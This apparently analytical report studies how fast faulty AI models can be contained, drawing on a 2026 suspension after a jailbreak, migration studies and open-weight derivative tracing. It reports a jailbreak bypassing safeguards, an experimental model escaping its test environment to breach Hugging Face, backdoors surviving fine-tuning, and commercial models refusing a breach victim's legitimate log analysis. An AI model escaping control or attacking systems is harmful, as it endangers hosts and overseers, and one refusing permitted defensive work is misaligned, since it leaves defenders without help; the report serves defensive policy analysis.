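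Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

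Outside records show that the suspension took effect within hours. Anthropic posted a notice of it at 8:50pm, according to IsDown (2026), a service that collects companies' outage notices. At about 9:26pm, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Meanwhile, the programmer Willison (2026) had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

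Willison's log covers only one account, and other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that the shutdown happened late on Friday. Willison's access ended between one request and the next, so most of the delay was probably spent reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the change.

Firms that had built Fable 5 into their products posted notices over the following hours. The workspace company Notion announced at about 11:04pm that it had disabled the model (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). The web-hosting company Netlify reported at 4:25am that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing (Pingoru, *AI Gateway*, 2026). The model may have stopped working in both products well before these notices were posted.

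To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. It did not announce any change to the model's weights. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was partly because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the older model Opus 4.8, so a coding agent may change models partway through a repair.

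On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, comprising more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and API the next day. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer, though Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible. Switching the models off had taken less than five hours, while Fable 5's return took over 18 days. Anthropic does not say when the classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of that time was spent on engineering and how much on negotiation.

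The case shows that a provider can stop a model quickly once it decides to, but it is little evidence of how quickly a provider would detect a misaligned model. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and the government decided that it justified a shutdown. The concern was that people would misuse the model, and nobody reported that agents running on it were doing damage on their own.

The bypass may not have been serious. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it also said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

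To make such decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easy the technique is to find. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

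The scale poorly fits a fault like the one in the 400-firm example. Two of its four scores measure how easily an attacker can find and use a technique, but a model with a bad disposition can cause harm without an attacker. A provider that saw 400 agents disabling backup checks would still have to decide, without an agreed standard, whether to shut off a model that hundreds of millions of people might rely on.

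### Containment and service recovery

When a provider shuts down a model, the model almost immediately stops proposing commands, even if nobody at the deploying firm has read the provider's warning. The shutdown doesn't revoke credentials or stop scripts that the agent left running, and it doesn't prevent a reseller from serving a different model under the same name. Restoring service depends on each deployer and can take months.

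The best evidence on recovery comes from ordinary retirements, when a provider switches off an old model on a date it has announced. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Kim searched for code changes from 2024 to September 2026 that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects. Of these changes, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those involved a model or service that the provider had already shut down.

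In this last group, 72 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date. Two coders checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62 per cent were real migrations. The rest were false matches, mostly updates to lists of models or documentation. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the share of changes after shutdown to 82 per cent (95 per cent interval 79 to 84). Only 9 per cent of these late changes came within a week of the shutdown, 27 per cent within a month and 55 per cent within three months.

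A late migration doesn't always mean the application was broken in the meantime. Of the genuine late migrations in the sample, the coders classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of breakage. Some of these applications were probably not in use. On these figures, about a third of all migrations were clear repairs after the model was no longer available.

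The study could understate or overstate how long businesses take to migrate. It leaves out projects that never migrated, and including them would make recovery look slower. But it covers only public code, much of which nobody is paid to maintain, and a bank with engineers on call should react faster. In Kim's data, though, popular projects with over 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) were as late as those with none.

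Kim also found that projects given longer notice were less likely to migrate late. In a statistical model of the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, doubling the notice cut the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65 per cent. If 80 per cent of projects would otherwise have been late, cutting the odds by 61 per cent would reduce that share to about 61 per cent. The table shows the share of projects that migrated late for some of the retirements, before the correction for false matches.

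| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Late changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The effect of notice may be smaller than the statistical model suggests. Anthropic gave nearly all the notices of under four months, and OpenAI gave all the longer ones, so the comparison also reflects any other differences between the two companies' customers. The simple average of the late shares is about 89 per cent for six Anthropic retirements with two to four months' notice, and 77 per cent for five OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice. The Assistants API is an outlier, but leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, and Kim points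 out that this may itself have made people plan ahead.

In an emergency, developers get no notice. Applications that use agents are among the harder ones to repair. The median migration of a simple application added 6 lines of code in 2 files, while one with agents or tools added 63 lines in 5 files. Applications with a fine-tuned model needed 693 lines in 14 files, because the tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. Projects that already had a software layer for switching between models needed smaller repairs, but 70 per cent of their changes were still late.

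Stopping a model can also cause problems, especially if the application hides the error from its users, as happened in about 8 per cent of the genuine migrations. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. If an agent that checks a firm's backups each night failed in the same way, the faulty model would be contained, but the firm may not know that its backups were no longer being checked.

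Firms can recover much faster if they have a replacement ready. When Notion disabled Fable 5, it immediately moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. The personal agent simply lost access to Fable 5, and Notion closed the incident more than 18 days later. The error message in Willison's log also included an instruction for users to switch to Opus 4.8.

But the replacement may have the same fault. Of the 2,236 migrations in Kim's data that named the new model, roughly 70 per cent stayed with the provider that had retired the old one, and only 8 per cent moved to a different provider. Most of the others added a second provider. Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 got a model that could find the same vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. That was harmless if Anthropic was right about the bypass. But if the problem had been a disposition that both models shared, the switch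 would have restored service by giving another faulty model the same access.

### Faults that arrive through the channel

OpenAI removed the sycophantic GPT-4o through the same channel that had delivered it to users a few days earlier. Similarly, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's post-mortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). One affected some requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the final week, and another lasted from 26 August to 5 September (Willison, 2025). On 12 September, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes and put fixes in place for all of the reported problems (*Model output quality*, 2025).

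These bugs affected only some users. Anthropic estimated that the month-long one affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. A limited fault does less damage but is harder to find, because most users see nothing wrong and complaints from the rest look like routine ones.

The company had the same difficulty in 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights:

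- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the agent did, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so the agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
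- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second of these matters most for privileged agents, because an agent that forgets why it is doing something while it has rights over a live database could cause real damage. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic says that users' reports and reproducible examples helped it find and fix the problems.

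Customers who used their own software to call the same models through the API were unaffected, because the faults were in the agent's software and instructions. So firms that build their own agents have some protection from this kind of mistake even if they all use the same provider, although a fault in the weights would still affect them all.

Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make the agent less capable. Gradual rollouts limit how many customers a bad update reaches before someone notices, but when the update is a correction, they also leave some customers with the faulty version for longer. A provider therefore needs a faster route for emergencies, and changes sent that way will get less testing.

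Ordinary outages also reach users through the API provider. A fault on 17 July 2026 left users unable to select Fable 5 for 71 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

### Refusals during the Hugging Face breach

A provider's safeguards can fail its customers just when they need help. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the attack came from an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

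Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to help analyse the attack's log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

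Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to switch models in the middle of an incident, but many firms do not. If agents at 400 firms started damaging databases on the same day, all the firms would want to analyse similar logs at once. A safeguard that blocked one firm would probably block most of the others that used the same provider. Shortly before the breach, Anthropic trained a more cautious classifier for Fable 5, which may have made refusals to analyse such logs more likely.

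Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, says the problem was that the provider had no way to verify who was asking. It proposes a way for a security team to prove that logs came from its own systems, so that the provider could make a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own technology here, but its diagnosis seems right, since the models presumably could read the logs. Until something like this exists, a provider that relaxes its safeguards for defenders will also relax them for attackers who pose as defenders.

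### A compromised provider

The same incident reached into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done there and at Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

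Controlling the models a company serves takes much more than access to its network. An intruder who gained that control could change a model's instructions or weights for every customer, much as attackers in 2020 hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. Deployers would find the change hard to notice, because they can't inspect the weights and are used to small changes in behaviour. Their tests might miss a backdoor that responded only to a rare trigger.

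The provider can make a harmful change to the model less likely by requiring several people to approve each change and by keeping a trusted copy of the previous version. If it loses control of its serving systems, it may also lose the ability to switch the model off. A deployer that suspects the provider has lost control should cancel its agents' credentials without waiting for the provider to act.

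### Government orders

The June suspension also shows how a government can use a central channel. The government needed to send only one letter, which according to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because the provider couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The ban also affected security teams. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 executives from technology and security companies asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that blunt restrictions could push people towards less transparent workarounds. Customers who turned to unofficial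 resellers, for example, would be harder to reach in a real emergency.

People disagreed about the government's motives. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

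The power to order a shutdown is still valuable. If a provider were slow to act on a dangerous fault, perhaps because the model brought in much of its revenue, a government order might be the only way to stop the model. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The weakness in June was that one disputed report could lead to a worldwide shutdown within hours, and customers had no way to know how long it would last.

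Such orders may also affect which models developers publish and which ones firms choose. OpenMined cites reports that the government's leverage over hosted models is pushing some developers towards open weights, which no provider can switch off. If the firms with the most sensitive systems also move to open weights, corrections made through API providers will reach less of the privileged access where they would be most useful.

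### When customers want the old model back

A provider that can withdraw a model may still delay doing so if customers object. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but restored it after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months later, on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studies Keep4o, the movement to keep GPT-4o available. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by theme and argument. About 40 per cent of the posts with enough text to interpret gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the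 lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 2.3 per cent of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o or ways to move to them.

The posts came from people committed enough to use the hashtag, averaging almost ten posts per account, so the sample doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way. Most of the posters were presumably individuals who liked talking to the model, and a firm is less likely to feel attached to the agent that repairs its databases. But the executives' letter in June shows that business customers also resist losing a model they rely on, and these customers have more influence than most people on X.

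OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to make way for a newer model, so it had little reason not to bring it back. A provider with clear evidence that agents were destroying data would have a much stronger reason to keep a model offline. But early evidence is often unclear, and customers may like a model because of its fault. If an agent finishes repairs faster than other agents because it skips safety checks, the firms that use it will see the speed every day, and most will not yet have lost any data when the provider tries to withdraw the model.

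## Replacing open weights that are already in use

Customers can keep a faulty open-weight model without protesting, because nobody can take it away. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each of the 400 firms then has to hear the warning, realise it applies to one of its own systems, and replace or patch its copy.

Firms that run derivatives are the most likely to miss the warning. As an invented example, suppose that 160 firms run the developer's original release, 140 run a fine-tuned version that someone else published, and 100 run a fine-tune of that fine-tune. If the warning gets through each link in the chain 80 per cent of the time, the expected number of firms that hear it is

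160 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.8² + 100 × 0.8³ ≈ 269

The other 131 keep running the faulty model without knowing that anything is wrong.

### Finding the fault

Open weights have an advantage at the start of this process. Anyone can download the model, study its internal activity and test it for as long as they like, and the developer can't cut off their access. Much of the research on inherited faults depends on being able to do this. Tan, Zhan and Glass all retrained or edited the weights of the models they studied, which outsiders can't freely do with a model behind an API. Ogawa and colleagues mention a recent method for detecting backdoors in derivatives that works less well without the base model's weights.

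Outsiders have already found faults this way. Bot Mutiny cites a finding from the House committees' report that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A firm whose work never touches on politics would probably not discover this flaw alone.

Faults that appear only in everyday use may take longer to find, because the developer of an open model doesn't receive its users' traffic as an API provider does. Someone has to compare incidents from different firms before anybody suspects the model. A commercial host with many customers could notice the pattern if its contracts let it examine their traffic.

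### Flagged models that stay in use

The most detailed evidence on what happens after a warning concerns security flaws in model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. A common problem is the pickle file format, which can hide code that runs when someone loads the model. A newer format, SafeTensors, avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of their layout.

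The researchers then searched for the flagged models in public code, software packages, other models and web applications.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| As the base of other models | 136 | 419 derivatives |
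| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The small model distilbert-student, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, has over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories, although Hugging Face displays the warning about it. Other people had made 24 fine-tuned versions, only four of which had moved to SafeTensors. Scanners had not checked most of the 24, so it is unclear how many contain the original flaw. Five repositories also included the model in container images, which are frozen bundles of a program and everything it needs. Anyone who runs one of these images keeps the old file until someone rebuilds the image.

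The figure of 5,040 repositories probably overstates how many working products use flagged models. The model with the most mentions is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only non-test Python files, 817 repositories remained. In other ways the count may be too low, because the study leaves out private code and identifies derivatives through a label that publishers fill in voluntarily. The study also doesn't report when each developer added the model, so it measures how much use remains after a warning but not how quickly people respond.

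The code helps explain why warnings fail. Nguyen and colleagues found no check of a model's origin or safety in the recurring patterns they extracted from the 817 repositories. Many programs passed the model's name to a loading function, and some also switched on a setting that lets code from the model's page run on the user's machine. A warning on a web page has no effect on such a program unless someone reads it and edits the code.

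### From unsafe files to bad dispositions

A warning about a bad disposition would go out through the same channels, so it would probably not reach many of the same people. It would appear on one model's page, but not on the fine-tunes, packages and container images made from that model.

Dispositions would be much harder to detect and correct. A scanner can find suspicious code in a pickle file within seconds, without running the model, but no comparable scanner exists for dispositions. Converting a file to SafeTensors doesn't change the weights, so the application should work as before. Correcting a disposition does change them, so the owner then has to check that the agent still does its job. If the owners of 20 out of 24 fine-tunes hadn't converted their files, it is hard to expect more of them to correct a disposition.

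But they may have had good reasons to ignore the problem. The flagged models include mainstream ones such as YOLO11, an image-recognition model from Ultralytics, and a developer who trusts the publisher may reasonably judge the risk small. News that agents at other firms had destroyed live databases would get more attention than a warning about a file format.

Derivatives also inherit file flaws and dispositions in different ways. Whether a fine-tune's file is unsafe depends on how its maker saved it, while whether it keeps its parent's disposition depends on the training. Training removed most of Zhan's ordinary backdoors but left many of Tan's jailbreaks working. The four fine-tunes that moved to SafeTensors would therefore pass a file scan but could still have any bad disposition of the original model.

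### Tracing unlabelled derivatives

A firm can act on a warning about a base model only if it knows that its own model was built from that base. Publishers often omit or misstate which base model they used, and there are a great many derivatives to sort through.

If the weights of both models are available, a researcher can compare them directly. If the model is inside a commercial product, only its answers may be available. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, developed a method for that situation. They give every model the same 600 prompts from six public datasets and use a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They join the lists into one long vector E and shrink it with a fixed random matrix A:

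τ = A · E

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so two models with similar answers get similar short vectors τ. The method revealed undocumented relationships when applied to 305 models from 153 organisations, and it also works on models behind an API. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so the method can't identify which is the parent. Two models might also give similar answers because one was trained on the other's outputs, even if they share no weights.

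Direction matters when a fault first appeared in a derivative, because the derivative's own fine-tunes may have inherited it while the base model is sound. Ogawa and colleagues infer direction from the way fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable. For each fine-tuning task, they take a set of examples and calculate

δ(f → m) = average of [S(m) − S(f)]

where S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a base model was fine-tuned on medical questions to make model A, and A was then fine-tuned on legal questions to make model B. Compared with the base, B has improved on both medicine and law. Compared with A, it has improved only on law, so A is the better candidate for its parent. With the comparison reversed, A is worse than B on law, which suggests that B is not A's parent. The method, TRACE-Edge, scores every ordered pair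 of models like this and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

TRACE-Edge found the true parent 74 per cent of the time in tests that used the actual fine-tuning examples. A firm that hired a contractor to fine-tune a model would have those examples. Someone tracing a fault through strangers' models would have to use similar ones. That test was harder, but TRACE-Edge still did better on average than an older method of comparing outputs.

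The method also has requirements that a search of the whole economy wouldn't meet. The tester must be able to read token probabilities, which many commercial products don't reveal, and must know every task used to fine-tune any model in the family. No intermediate model can be missing, and the method doesn't cover merged models. For now, it is better suited to checking a supplier's account of where a model came from than to finding unknown users.

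It may be simpler to test each publicly available derivative for the fault. If a test took one hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour, testing the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would cost about $300,000. Testing large models would cost more, but a government or Hugging Face could afford it. The harder cases are derivatives that firms made for themselves and never published.

### Patching a fine-tune

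When a corrected base model is released, a firm that runs a fine-tuned version of the old one has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights before it can switch. If the firm downloaded its fine-tuned model from a stranger, it may have neither the training data nor the recipe. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter avoids retraining by adding a small patch to the existing weights.

To make the patch, the researchers run the base developer's safety-trained model on different kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. In the simplest version, they subtract the model's average internal activity on the harmless prompts from its average on the harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing harm. They convert this direction into a change to the weights that pushes a model's activity along it. The patch takes little storage, because two lists of 2,048 numbers can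 specify the change to a matrix of about 4.2 million. The same patch fits any fine-tune of the same base, and the model's owner can remove it if it causes trouble.

The patch was tested on public fine-tunes of two small models, which were scored on misuse, cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. The Llama 3.2 1B fine-tunes scored an average of 4.2 points lower than Meta's own version, and the patch recovered about 2.3 of those points, or 55 per cent. On the misuse tests alone, the fine-tunes scored an average of 4.9 points lower and the patch added 8.5, so the patched models did better than Meta's.

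The patch recovered less, about 36 per cent of the average loss, in fine-tunes of Qwen3 1.7B. Fine-tuning had not lowered these models' misuse scores on average, and most of the damage came from refusing too many harmless requests. The methods of making the patch that improved safety the most also tended to reduce general ability more or increase needless refusals. A firm would quickly notice if its repair agent began refusing ordinary repairs.

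Han and Takahashi also tested a few larger models, with 8 and 27 billion weights. They don't claim that the patch can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. They also warn that publishing a patch is risky, because anyone who has the direction can subtract it instead of adding it, which weakens a model's refusals.

The patch would not fix the habit in the 400-firm example, because an agent that disables a backup check isn't complying with a harmful request. Someone would have to find a direction for that habit, which may not correspond to a single direction. If it did, one capable team could do the difficult work once for each base model and distribute the patch as a small file. Each of the 400 firms would still need to hear about the patch, know which base model it uses, install the file, and test the result.

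### Hubs, hosts and other partial channels

Model hubs can deliver replacement files as well as display warnings. By default, Transformers, the library that many developers use to run open models, looks for the current files under the model name given in the program. If the publisher replaces those files, programs that load the model by name receive the new version when they next start with an internet connection. The hub thus acts as a small central channel for updates, which can deliver a bad update as easily as a fix. A deployer can block both by specifying an exact version or by loading the model from its own disk.

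Some developers require users to log in and share contact details before they download a model from Hugging Face. This gives the developer a list of people to warn, although it leaves out anyone who got the model from a colleague or from a copy that someone else uploaded.

Commercial hosts are probably the best partial means of replacing open weights already in use, because each can replace or stop a model for all its customers. Cloud companies that only rent out machines are less useful because they don't normally inspect which weights a customer runs. They can switch a machine off, but the customer or an investigator would need to tell them which machines to stop.

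Licences give the developer little control over copies already in use. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model and doesn't require them to install updates. A stricter licence could require large users to register and to replace any version the developer recalls. It would bind only firms that knew they were using the model, and the developer might have to sue to enforce it. IANS points out that a firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for later versions.

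Export controls stopped Fable 5 within hours because one company controlled the weights. They have much less effect on weights that are already public. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it, but American firms can still download its models. Chinese controls might also make a correction harder to get. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If a restriction covered a corrected version, American deployers would be left with the faulty one.

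Procurement rules could reach firms that none of these channels can. The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with what Bot Mutiny describes as a narrow waiver process. They also want to keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. To comply, a contractor would have to find out which models it runs, and that knowledge would be useful whatever the next fault is. Because the ban depends on where a model comes from, it would not address a dangerous disposition in an American open model.

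### The comparison with Huawei

To argue for acting early, the committees cite the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Smalley reports that the committees expect that removing Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

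Their own evidence only partly supports that estimate. DoorDash told them that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. A carrier has to send workers to every tower to replace its radios, while a firm can often replace a model by changing a few files and testing the result. DoorDash has engineers who already evaluate many models, so other firms may be slower. Even so, replacing each copy of a model probably costs much less than replacing a radio.

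The committees are more convincing when they argue that derivatives are harder to find than equipment. Officials have had trouble even with equipment. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an investigation found Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns.

A ban might also push firms that use Chinese models onto the same few American models, or onto closed models behind an API. In the independent ranking that the committees cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees' proposal for a national effort to build American open-weight models could widen the choice, but only after developers have trained models that firms want to use.

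### Recording which models are running

Two of the committees' 12 recommendations, a standard for recording a model's origins and the AI bill of materials, deal directly with the tracing problem. If every supplier kept accurate records, a firm that heard about a faulty base model could find out the same day which of its products used it. Such record-keeping is probably the report's most useful proposal for correcting open models, because it shortens the search without giving anyone power over the copies.

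The records would need to include every ancestor of a model, since a list of immediate parents would not show the original model after a second fine-tune. Somebody would also have to check them. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention its base model, Kimi K2.5, and a company with a commercial reason to leave out a base model might also omit it from the records. Tests like those of Ogawa and Wu could help an auditor detect false entries.

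Even a complete record of a model's ancestors would not show what it learned through distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, in a joint advisory, of training on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A bill of materials that listed only base models would not connect Kimi with Claude, although a fault in one might be a good reason to test the other.

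The advisory described in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* is mainly about protecting American developers. As immediate actions, the agencies want AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. None of these actions would help a firm replace a Chinese model it already runs.

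Altering answers could make shared faults worse. If a Chinese developer trains on the altered answers and publishes the weights, the errors may end up in models that American firms run with access to their own systems. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises another objection, that ordinary customers whom a provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. It also reports that the agencies describe the campaigns only as "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

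### The case for keeping control of the weights

Supporters of open weights dispute that the lack of a central channel is a defect. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes the Llama models, argued in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that many organisations don't want a provider to be able to change their model or stop serving it. He also argued that open models should be safer because more people can scrutinise them. Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, so openness cost it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

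Events in 2026 support the first argument. A firm with its own copy of an open model kept working when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and Anthropic's faulty updates to Claude Code could affect it only if it used Claude Code. During the July breach, Hugging Face's security team got the help it needed from an open model after the commercial ones refused. A deployer can also repair an open model whose developer has lost interest or gone out of business. Customers of a closed model have to wait for the provider, which may not agree that there is a fault.

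Outside scrutiny of open weights makes it more likely that someone finds a fault, but it can't make the people running a copy read the findings. Outsiders examined the models on Hugging Face and publicly flagged nearly 17,000 of them, yet thousands of projects still referred to the flagged models in their code.

How much this matters depends on which firms are slow. If 40 of the 400 firms have strong engineering teams and hold 80 per cent of the privileged access, they could remove most of the danger by responding quickly, even if the other 360 did nothing for months. But a small firm can also hold very sensitive access, and the contractor who installed its agent may have left. Most of the carriers that kept buying Huawei equipment after the 2012 warning were small and rural.

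## Comparing containment times, and what deployers can do themselves

A small firm that takes a year to replace a faulty model can add more danger than a large firm that takes a day. We can account for both size and delay by measuring exposure as the number of footholds multiplied by the number of days the faulty model can use them. One agent that keeps its database password for 30 days after a trigger arrives adds 30 foothold-days, as do 30 agents that each keep theirs for one day.

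In the invented economy of 1,000 footholds, a model fault could reach 200 of them under either arrangement. Suppose someone notices a fault in the API-served model after 10 days and the provider stops the model a day later. The exposure is 200 footholds × 11 days, or 2,200 foothold-days.

In the open-weight case, someone also notices after 10 days and takes three more to publicise the fault. The number of footholds still running the faulty model then halves every 60 days, so that 100 remain two months after the warning, 50 after four months and about three after a year. Because of these stragglers, the average wait is longer than the half-life. It is 60 / ln 2, or about 87 days, which gives

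200 × (10 + 3 + 86.6) ≈ 19,900

With N footholds, d days to notice the fault, s days to stop the model, p days to publicise the fault and a half-life of h days, the general formulas are

API exposure = N(d + s)

open-weight exposure = N(d + p + h / ln 2)

The containment time for open-weight models is about nine times that for API-served models. Nearly all of the difference comes from the replacement tail, the period after a warning when some deployers still run the faulty model.

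### Evidence for the inputs

The best-supported estimate is the one day to stop an API model, since Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within five hours of the government's order. The estimate of 10 days to notice a fault is much less certain. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days and Claude Code's memory bug lasted 15 days, but neither case involved a misaligned agent with privileged access. The estimate of three days to publicise a fault is a guess.

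Nobody seems to have timed how fast firms replace a faulty open model, and Nguyen and colleagues measured only how many flagged models stayed in use. The closest analogy is probably software patching. For Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the security company Qualys analysed over a billion records of flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). In 2025, 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024.

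If the number of open cases fell at a steady rate that left 35 per cent at day 28, the half-life would be about 18.5 days and the open-weight exposure would fall to about 7,900 foothold-days. But 9 per cent of the cases had no near-term prospect of a fix. If those cases stay open for the whole year, the average wait in the first year rises to 53 days and the exposure to about 13,200 foothold-days. They then account for about 60 per cent of the exposure after the warning, so speeding up the typical firm would help less than finding the firms that never respond.

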